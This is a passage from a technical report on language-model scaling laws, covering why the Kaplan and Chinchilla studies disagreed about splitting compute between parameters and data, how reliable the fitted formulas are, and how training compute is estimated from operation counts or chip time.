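By the refitted formula, replacing Gopher's split between model size and data with the best split lowers the loss by only about 0.02, or one percent. Differences in loss that look negligible can therefore accompany large differences in test scores, although the relation between loss and scores is much less regular than the scaling law.

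The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the split between model size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different mix of text and a modified vocabulary. In Hoffmann and colleagues' smaller tests, the newer optimizer lowered the loss by itself, so it probably accounts for some of Chinchilla's lead. They also warned that Chinchilla, trained on four times as much text, was more likely to have seen some of the test material, so they put less weight on the language-modelling tests than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

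"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports a smaller, more controlled experiment, which compared two models trained with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size the paper recommends for that much compute, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues recommend. Both had the same depth-to-width ratio, batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

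### Why compute became the common quantity

Predicting a model's loss requires both its parameter count and the amount of training data. Training compute combines the two, and it determines both if the developer split it well between them. Developers also know their compute first because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, a company usually knows how many chips it has and for how long before it designs the model.

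Scaling laws gave researchers a new reason to compare models by compute. When OpenAI published *AI and Compute* in 2018, compute was a convenient measure of effort. With a scaling law, researchers could use it to predict results, but only under certain conditions.

For loss to follow compute closely, the developer must split the compute reasonably well between model size and data, as the table of alternatives shows. The models must also share a recipe, meaning the network design, the optimizer and the other training settings. The constants A, B, α and β describe one recipe, and a better recipe has a lower loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues saw this when they trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on the same text as transformers. The LSTMs matched the transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) compared a set of models that share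 one recipe with several families of finished models that had been through post-training. Loss followed compute much less cleanly in the finished models, which are the ones most people want to compare.

Losses are comparable only if the data is the same as well. Some text is easier to predict than other text. For example, Chinchilla's loss per byte on computer code is about half its loss on web pages. The vocabulary also affects the loss, since a model that works with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Two companies' published losses may therefore measure different things. The best split of compute between model size and data seems to depend less on the kind of text. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on other datasets, the exponent for model size was 0.50 for a different collection of web text and 0.53 for code.

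Even a single dataset contains different kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models at matched levels of compute and argue that a clean overall trend averages over kinds of text on which performance can scale differently. A law fitted to the average doesn't show how fast a model improves on any one kind.

Finally, the formula predicts only pretraining loss. It has no term for post-training, and its data term assumes that no text is repeated, because all of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs stopped before completing one pass through the dataset.

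These conditions hold well within one laboratory's series of experiments, but much less well in a public database that lists models from dozens of companies over 15 years. There, compute still gives a rough idea of which models had the most resources, but the scaling law doesn't justify reading small differences in compute as differences in quality.

### Small models trained on extra data

Developers often deliberately depart from the split between model size and data that minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, because that calculation does not include the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more data, which costs more to train but is cheaper to run. People in the field call this overtraining, although the extra data still improves the model.

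The 7-billion-parameter model in the table, for example, has a predicted loss of 2.031. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, a developer could reach the same loss by training a 30-billion-parameter model on 570 billion tokens, using about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model needs nearly six times as much training compute, but at two FLOP per parameter it takes only 14 billion FLOP to process each token in use, compared with 60 billion for the larger one. After about 10 trillion tokens, these savings offset the extra training compute. A widely used model can process that many tokens, so choosing the smaller model may be sensible.

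For anyone who compares models by training compute, this is a problem. The Commission's small "Model E" took more compute to train than GPT-3, yet the refitted formula gives it a loss of 2.14, compared with 2.01 for GPT-3. Most of that comes from the parameter term, which alone adds 0.30, so even unlimited data could not bring the loss below 2.11. If both models used the same recipe, the one with more training compute would be clearly worse. (In reality a recent small model has a much better recipe than GPT-3 had, so this says nothing about how the two would actually compare.)

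These examples extrapolate the formula a long way, since none of Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted runs used more than 500 billion tokens. Some evidence suggests that such laws still hold under moderate overtraining. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a related law to small models and tested it on models 2 to 20 times larger, with up to about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times Chinchilla's ratio. The law predicted the larger models' results well. This supports applying such laws to models trained on a few times the compute-optimal amount of data, but Model E, with about 21,000 tokens per parameter, is far outside the tested range.

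Researchers still commonly train models with the best split of compute between model size and data. Marin, a team that develops open models, designed its Delphi series this way, but its *About Delphi* says a smaller, overtrained model may be a better choice for heavy use.

### How dependable are the fits?

Besiroglu and colleagues' correction changed the constants substantially, and the new ones are still uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of its value. The recommended split of compute between model size and data is less uncertain, because errors in the constants partly cancel. The exponent for model size is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02.

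*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the Chinchilla results depend on accurate parameter counts by deliberately altering those counts in the original data. The main results held under fairly large changes. Additive or systematic errors were the most damaging, because they could make the best number of tokens per parameter vary with scale when it had been almost constant.

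The second method has a different weakness. It fits a symmetrical parabola, but the loss usually rises faster on one side of the minimum than on the other. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this mismatch biases the estimated best model size even when the data contain no noise. Using the published experiments for Llama 3, a Meta model with a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, they estimated that the bias would have made the model too small and wasted about $1.4 million (90 percent confidence interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million), a minor error for a project of that size.

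Predicting the loss of much larger runs is harder. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

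This range covers the extremes, so a typical error would be smaller. Part of the spread also arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit, which can be fixed. But better fitting doesn't remove the problem. In an artificial example, two fits with errors within one percent of the minimum still gave results that differed by a factor of 75.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), measurement errors in the smallest and largest runs affect the fitted line most because they change its slope, while an error in the middle only shifts it slightly. Researchers can repeat the largest runs the fewest times because they take the most compute, so these influential points may also be the least certain.

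*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared whole prediction methods, including how researchers choose which runs to do. It used over 1,000 training runs of language models and over 1,000 of models that match images with text. These runs produced 4,524 and 8,024 checkpoints respectively (saved copies of a model at some point in training). A program built from the checkpoints estimates how any other run in the same range would turn out, so a method can be tested in seconds. For language models, each method could use runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and had to predict the best result at 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

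No combination of methods was best for both language models and image-text models. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula generally predicted the loss better than a simple power law did. It was less reliable for predicting the best model size, which depends on the ratio αA/βB, because quite different values of that ratio can fit the data about equally well. It failed to predict the best size for the image-text models because C = 6ND is a poor estimate of their compute. A power law fitted directly to the best size at each compute budget worked for both kinds of model. Small differences between methods may not be meaningful, because the largest language model tested had only a billion parameters and the results come from simulated training.

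Despite these warnings, some forecasts have been very accurate. Before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOP, Marin published a prediction based on runs with 300 times less compute. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of the smaller models, reports that the largest model's final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast. Similar laws work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle collisions, using runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and then trained five larger models. The average error was 0.26 percent and the worst was 0.66 percent.

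Delphi's success depended on both the fitting method and the consistent recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) tried several methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The Marin team's forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. For comparison, the formula gives a gap of about 0.02 between Gopher's split and the best one.

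Loss falls so slowly as compute increases that a small error in predicted loss means a large error in the estimated compute needed to reach it. Near Gopher's compute budget, doubling compute lowers the loss by about 0.018, which is less than one percent, so a loss forecast that is off by that amount puts the compute estimate off by a factor of two.

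## Why did two major studies disagree about how to spend the same compute?

The two best-known studies of scaling laws gave developers conflicting advice about how to divide extra compute between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the growth at roughly C^0.5. Because C = 6ND, the number of tokens must grow as C^0.27 by the first rule and roughly C^0.5 by the second.

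| Growth in compute | Parameters (Kaplan) | Tokens (Kaplan) | Parameters (Hoffmann) | Tokens (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.4× | 1.9× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 29× | 3.5× | 10× | 10× |

When training compute increases a hundredfold, the number of tokens per parameter falls to about an eighth under Kaplan and colleagues' rule but stays the same under the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues.

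The two rules roughly agree for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the older rule as N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73. If the newer rule means 20 tokens per parameter, both rules give about 340 million parameters at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is within the range of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. At Gopher's training compute, which was about 40,000 times larger, the older rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

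Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and developers acted accordingly. Most of the large models of the next two years were trained on around 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates from the fitted formulas that switching to the newer rule had the same effect as using 1.75 times as much compute at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 4 times as much at the scale of PaLM.

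### The first explanation: learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start of a run (warmup) and then lower it gradually (decay). Kaplan and colleagues planned almost all their runs for 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, so the learning rate took 131 billion tokens to decay to zero. To find out how well a model performed with less data, they read its loss partway through the run.

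Hoffmann and colleagues objected that these losses, measured partway through longer runs, were too high. After 5 billion tokens of such a run, the learning rate is still close to its maximum, and a run planned to end there would have reached a lower loss. They argued that the high readings made short runs look worse than they were and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They also pointed out that many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million. The trend, they added, seemed to curve slightly with scale.

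Kaplan and colleagues tested learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and found the choice "mostly irrelevant" as long as the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. But their test runs continued until the loss had nearly stopped falling, and they listed shorter runs among the things they had not explored.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a learning-rate schedule badly matched to the length of training raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and data. If it raised the loss equally in every run, the best split would stay the same. For two years, the mismatched schedule was nevertheless the standard explanation for why the two studies disagreed.

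### Embedding parameters

In June 2024, two groups independently published tests of why the studies disagreed. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that most of the gap could come from which parameters each study counted.

A language model has a table, called the embedding, that holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Hoffmann and colleagues included this table in N, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out. Kaplan and colleagues had a good reason to do so. When they included embeddings, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but when they excluded them, models of different depths fell on a single line. However, their models used the table twice. At the input, the model only looks up a token's entry, which takes almost no arithmetic. At the output, it multiplies by the whole table to score every token,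 which takes as much arithmetic as any other layer of the same size. Leaving the table out of N therefore left out the output computation too.

The omission matters only for small models. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, the parameters in its layers increase with the cube of its width, while the embedding increases only with the width itself. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' study and got

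total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N excludes the embedding.

| Parameters without the embedding | Embedding parameters | Embedding's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% |
| 100 billion | 220 million | 0.2% |

Leaving out the embedding therefore makes small models appear to use much less compute than they do. The best model seems too small at low compute budgets and about the right size at high ones, so a line fitted through all the points is too steep.

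To estimate how much too steep the slope would be, Pearce and Song put the relation into Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula. They simulated training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range Kaplan and colleagues used, and fitted a power law to the size of the best model at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula therefore gives nearly the same exponent as Kaplan and colleagues found, when size and compute are measured in Kaplan and colleagues' way.

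When N excludes the embedding parameters, the relation is no longer strictly a power law. With the corrected constants, Pearce and Song's equation gives a local exponent of 0.76 for the smallest models, rising to almost 1 at around 2 million parameters and then falling towards 0.51. A straight line fitted over this range averages over the changing exponent and cannot be safely extended to larger models.

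The simulation does push the loss formula far below the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, which started at tens of millions of parameters. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. They then varied the learning-rate schedule, counting all parameters each time:

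| Learning rate | Exponent |
|---|---|
| The same for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best for each model, one decay schedule per model (as in Kaplan) | 0.46 |
| Best for each model, decay matched to six training lengths (as in Hoffmann) | 0.49 |

Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' kind of schedule to Hoffmann and colleagues' raised the exponent slightly, although it should have fallen if the first explanation were right. These models are tiny and process only 16 tokens at a time, so a difference of 0.03 means little, but the 0.25 gap between the two ways of counting is hard to dismiss.

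### Removing the gap in steps

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result with real training runs and then changed one thing at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used OpenWebText2, which resembles the text Kaplan and colleagues trained on, and RefinedWeb, a larger collection of web pages.

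Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 from Kaplan and colleagues' raw measurements. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their fixed batch size was inefficient for some runs, so they corrected for it with a formula, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

| Experiment | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
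| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Leaving out the output layer understates the size of the largest model by 8 percent and of the smallest by 94 percent. Counting it lowers the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17.

Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for models of every size. For a small model on a small budget, that is at least as long as the entire best training run, so small models had to train on extra tokens to get past the warmup. Once budgets were large enough to cover those tokens, the best number of tokens grew only slowly, so it seemed that almost all additional compute should go toward larger models. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

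In the reproduction, the best runs never exceeded 10 billion tokens. By that point, the 131-billion-token schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so Hoffmann and colleagues were right that these runs had almost no learning-rate decay. But matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

**Optimizer settings.** With batches of 524,288 tokens, the best small models were updated only a few hundred times in an entire run. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, with batches of about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest. They also had to change a setting that controls how the optimizer averages over recent batches, because the usual value worked poorly with small batches.

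The last experiment kept the learning rate constant after warmup, and its exponent on RefinedWeb was within 0.6 percent of 0.5. The best models had 14 to 16 tokens per parameter at every budget, compared with 8 to 1,536 in the reproduction. Extended to Chinchilla's training compute, the fit gave a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. Learning rate decay therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two exponents, although it does lower the loss, and by more at larger scale.

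Porian and colleagues tuned the settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so the tuning could have favoured that ratio. They checked for this and estimated that the effect was small. Their models were also much smaller than most of those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

### How much of the gap was counting?

The final experiment has no decay, so it is fairest to measure the effect of the optimizer settings against the warmup experiment, which had almost none. On RefinedWeb, the total fall of 0.338 then divides into 0.129 from counting the output layer, 0.104 from warmup and 0.105 from the optimizer settings. Counting the output layer accounts for 38 percent of the fall on RefinedWeb and 48 percent on OpenWebText2. These shares might change if the corrections were made in a different order.

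Pearce and Song attribute more of the disagreement to counting, partly because they were explaining a smaller gap. They started from an exponent of 0.73, which already includes Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues got a similar exponent, 0.717, when they kept their tuned settings but restored the old warmup and the old way of counting. Counting and warmup together account for the gap between 0.717 and 0.5, but Porian and colleagues did not publish a separate figure for each. Pearce and Song's simulation reaches 0.74 without any warmup problem, so the effects in the two accounts can't simply be added together. Their simulation includes far smaller models than Porian and colleagues trained, and embedding parameters make up most of those models.

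The exact shares may be impossible to settle. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues' raw data is not public, so researchers study Porian and colleagues' runs instead.

Both groups agree that the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and operations changed their conclusion. This seems to have been the largest cause but not the only one, since a researcher who had counted correctly but kept the long warmup and fixed batch size would still have found an exponent of about 0.7. All the causes distorted the results most in small training runs. For example, better warmup and tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in Porian and colleagues' smallest runs and hardly changed it in the largest. Such errors change the slope of the fitted line, and extending the line to a model like Gopher turns that change into a tenfold disagreement.

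Whether to count the embedding matters little when comparing finished models by training compute. In a model with 100 billion parameters, it changes the total by about 0.2 percent. The choice can cause errors when small experiments are used to predict large runs, and studies still differ on it. Pearce and Song list some that count all parameters and others that leave out the embedding, and they recommend counting all parameters.

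### The error in Hoffmann and colleagues' third fit

The newer study had a problem too. Its faulty constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, had pulled the third method's exponent down to 0.454, below the results of the other two. The reported uncertainty interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such an interval would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

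The fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the program stopped too early. It also stopped early each time the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the constants barely changed and seemed very precise.

With the corrected constants, the third method agrees closely with the other two. At Gopher's training compute, its estimate of the best model size rises from 40 billion parameters to 72 billion, close to the first method's 67 billion.

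Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to within about 0.01 and left out five runs with unusually high losses, but Hoffmann's team confirmed their diagnosis. The mistake doesn't affect the dispute with Kaplan and colleagues, since it had pushed the third exponent further from 0.73.

### Work since 2024

Later studies mostly support the 2024 account. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained transformers with only two layers and found nearly equal growth in parameters and data when it counted the embedding. Without the embedding, the exponent for parameters was 0.742. This is close to 0.73, but the match may be partly luck, because the exponent for data was 0.386 and the two should add up to 1. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adopts Porian and colleagues' three causes in its survey of published exponents. *Agentic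 Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, attributing the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' use of losses from early in training.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that even Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter counts are ambiguous. The published sizes of all 50 models differ from what a standard formula gives for their dimensions, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. The best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they use. Their tests also help to explain why the embedding had such a large effect. If every count is wrong by the same percentage, the fitted constant A changes but the exponent α does not. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every count changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters in this way, α ranged from 0.20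 to 0.48.

Two other papers question how precisely the newer rule is known. Czech and colleagues found a bias in Hoffmann and colleagues' parabola method. If the runs at each budget are centred on the true best size, this bias shifts the recommended size by a constant factor and doesn't affect the exponent. Real experiments are less neatly centred, and on Meta's published runs for Llama 3, the method recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula did.

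*Skaling* (2026) combines the two studies' formulas. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so it predicts that extra text helps a larger model as much as a smaller one. The combined formula raises this sum to an additional fitted power, as Kaplan and colleagues' formula did, which lets the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. As compute grows, the best ratio of tokens to parameters under the combined formula moves further from the best ratio under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and the two differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest current models. Both ratios are extrapolations at that scale, so the difference is weak evidence against 20 tokens per parameter, but it shows how much a recommendation for the largest runs can depend on the choice of formula.

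## How is training compute estimated?

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, researchers usually estimate it in one of two ways. They can count the operations that the model's design and data require, or they can work from the chips and the length of the run. OpenAI used both methods in *AI and Compute*, and Epoch AI later wrote them up as procedures that other people could follow. (When a developer discloses too little for either, Epoch AI falls back on rougher evidence, such as benchmark scores.)

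### Counting operations

The counting method uses the formula

training compute = FLOP in one forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs.

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. The three covers the forward pass and a backward pass that costs about twice as much. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the number of training examples and epochs. If a paper omits the number of examples, multiply the batch size by the number of batches in an epoch. In a language model, each token counts as an example.
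2. Find the FLOP in a forward pass for one example. Some papers report it. Otherwise, list the model's layers, work out the FLOP for each and add them up. A layer that connects N inputs to M outputs takes about 2NM.
3. If the figure is in multiply-adds, double it.
4. Multiply the forward-pass FLOP by three, by the number of examples and by the number of epochs.

Anyone who has the model's code can use software for the second step. Measuring all of training this way is harder, as Marius Hobbhahn found when he tested 13 image-recognition networks for Epoch AI. Several packages that count only the forward pass agreed with one another. Nvidia's profiler, a program that records what a chip does, also covered the backward pass, but it missed some operations and counted others repeatedly, in one case 16 times. After he removed the duplicates, the backward pass took about twice as many operations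 as the forward pass for most networks, which supports the factor of three.

For a language model, the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, so the formula reduces to 6ND. The six is approximate. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, needed compute estimates for thousands of publicly shared models to calculate their carbon emissions. They put the usual range of the multiplier at five to eight and used six. If that range is right, 6ND could be 20 percent too high or 25 percent too low for an ordinary language model. The error can be much larger for other designs.

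### Where 6ND needs correcting

Convolutional networks such as ResNet break the rule because each layer slides small filters across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. Epoch AI's guide has an example with 16 filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels and 5 channels, which makes 2,000 weights. The layer applies them at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions, so one forward pass takes

2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 160 million FLOP.

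Two FLOP per parameter would have given 4,000 FLOP. A safer rule is two FLOP per connection, since each position has its own connections even though all positions share the same weights.

The guide's worked calculation for this example squares the height and width of the image instead of those of the filter, so its result of 1.024 × 10^12 FLOP is 6,400 times too high. The guide's table of layers has the correct formula, but the same error appears in the layer table of Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database. Anyone estimating an image model should therefore work from the number of connections.

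Embeddings need a smaller correction. N should leave out the input table, which takes almost no arithmetic, but include the output layer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a language model from the AI company Reflection, uses 23.4 billion parameters per token. Adding up the layers from the published dimensions shows that this number includes an input table of 0.78 billion. Without the table, N is 22.65 billion, and the compute estimate falls by 3 percent.

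The largest correction applies to mixture-of-experts models. In these, many layers contain a set of separate small networks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write the active parameters as

active parameters = always-used parameters + K × parameters per expert,

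where K is the number of experts that the router picks for each token. (If a model has several such layers, the expert term covers all of them.) The always-used part includes attention and the output layer. In a layer with 128 experts and K = 4, a token therefore uses about 3 percent of the experts but a larger share of the model.

In 6ND, N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists only 37 billion as active for each token. In most of its layers, a router selects eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give an estimate 18 times too high.

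### Attention over long inputs

Attention compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same sequence. The amount of arithmetic grows with the length of the sequence, but the number of parameters doesn't, so 6ND misses it. For a standard transformer, the missing share is roughly

L / (12d),

where L is the length of the sequence in tokens and d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token. For GPT-3 (L = 2,048 and d = 12,288), it was only 1.4 percent.

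For DeepSeek-V3 the correction is larger. The model has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and a head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. To relate a token to one earlier token, a head multiplies two lists of 192 numbers and then adds in a weighted list of 128. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, a token has about 2,048 earlier ones on average. With two FLOP per multiply-add and a factor of three for training, that makes

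61 × 128 × (192 + 128) × 2,048 × 2 × 3 ≈ 31 billion FLOP per token.

Six FLOP per active parameter gives 222 billion FLOP per token, and attention adds 14 percent, for a total of 253 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives about 250 billion. Its figure of 394 billion for Qwen-72B is less convincing, because six times 72 billion parameters is already 432 billion before counting attention.

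Attention can account for most of the compute when sequences are long. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained the model for 1,000 steps on sequences of about 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of about 128,000, with about 63 billion tokens in each phase. The same calculation gives 246 billion FLOP of attention per token in the first phase and 982 billion in the second. Over the two phases, 6ND would leave out nearly three quarters of the compute. The reported chip time is consistent with this, since this stage took about five times as many chip-hours per token as pretraining.

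The correction also depends on how many earlier tokens each layer attends to. Reflection pretrained Beam on sequences of 16,384 tokens, four times as long as DeepSeek-V3's, but attention accounted for only about 2 percent of the total. Most of Beam's attention layers attend to no more than the previous 512 tokens, and none attends across document boundaries within a sequence.

### Estimating from chips and time

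The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization.

1. Find the chip time. Some papers give the number of chips and the length of the run, and others give the product in GPU-days or GPU-hours.
2. Identify the chip and the number format that the developer used. If the paper doesn't name the chip, the institution and year may narrow it down. Google, for instance, usually trains on its own chips, called TPUs.
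3. Look up the chip's peak speed for that format. Nvidia's data sheets often include a higher figure that assumes "sparsity", a way of skipping some of the arithmetic, and Epoch AI advises ignoring it for training.
4. Multiply by the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieved. If the developer didn't report it, use a typical value for similar runs.

Epoch AI's example is iGPT-L, one version of OpenAI's Image GPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI said that training took roughly 2,500 days on Nvidia V100 chips but didn't give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30 percent:

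2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Two of the four inputs in this calculation are assumptions.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Developers mostly trained models in a 32-bit format (FP32) until about 2019, then moved to 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16), and some now do much of their training in an 8-bit format (FP8). Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can multiply more of them per second. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

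The number format doesn't affect the counting method, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. In the hardware method, a wrong guess about the format directly affects the estimate. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers trained it for a week on one V100 without reporting the format. The missing format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

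Recent models are often trained in a mix of number formats, so no single peak speed applies to the whole run. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of DeepSeek-V3's matrix multiplications and kept longer formats for attention, the output layer and the router. The usual workaround is to divide by the 16-bit peak in every case. Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI do this even for 8-bit runs. Their software reached 858 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip on Nvidia B300s, with a model of 1.2 trillion parameters. That is 38 percent of the B300's 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion, but only about 19 percent of its 8-bit peak. A utilization figure is hard to interpret unless the source also gives the peak speed used to calculate it, and an estimator has to use the same peak in step 3.

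### Why chips run below their peak speed

The peak speed on a chip's data sheet assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. But the units often wait for numbers to arrive from memory, because memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Chips in a large run also have to exchange results, and some sit idle while others finish. For DeepSeek-V3, communication between chips would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek ran the two at the same time, but this occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

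Training runs also lose time to failures. Beam's pretraining run recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days. After a typical restart, the run took about ten minutes to resume and another 50 to reach 95 percent of its normal speed.

Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Its older guide suggests 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other networks, and it collects a wide spread of examples:

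| Training run or test | Utilization |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% |
| OpenAI's assumption in *AI and Compute* | 33% |
| Language models trained by Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft researchers | 43–52% |
| Google's LaMDA | 56.5% |
| Image networks on a single chip (Hobbhahn) | 30–75% |

These are mostly older models in which every token uses all the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilization, because the chips must store and move many parameters but do little arithmetic with them for any one token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared small models with different numbers of experts. Average utilization was 35.7 percent with one expert and 22.0 percent with 32, and the models with 32 experts took a median of 1.69 times as many chip-hours. Beam, with 256 experts per layer, reached 21 percent in steady operation, and slow restarts brought the average down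 to 18 percent. Many leading open models now use this design, so 30 percent may be too high a default for them.

### Model and hardware utilization

Developers use "utilization" for two ratios, which differ because of a memory-saving technique called recomputation. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results that the backward pass uses later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so a developer can have the chips discard the results and recalculate them during the backward pass.

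If the chips recompute everything, they do the forward pass twice. The work per parameter per token rises from six FLOP to eight:

2 (forward) + 2 (forward again) + 4 (backward) = 8.

Hardware utilization counts all eight operations per parameter per token that the chips perform with full recomputation, while model utilization counts only the six that training requires without it. A run with full recomputation and 40 percent hardware utilization therefore has 30 percent model utilization.

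Model utilization is the right figure for comparing models, because recomputation adds arithmetic without adding training. Multiplying chip time by hardware utilization instead gives up to a third more than 6ND for the same run. Developers with more memory per chip can recompute less, so this method would make them appear to have trained their models less.

Recomputation also slows training. In a controlled test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every layer lowered throughput by about a fifth and peak memory use by about a quarter. Many developers recompute only part of the model, or nothing. DeepSeek recomputed only a few operations that take little compute, and Reflection needed no recomputation in Beam's pretraining, so the two kinds of utilization are close for both models.

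### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

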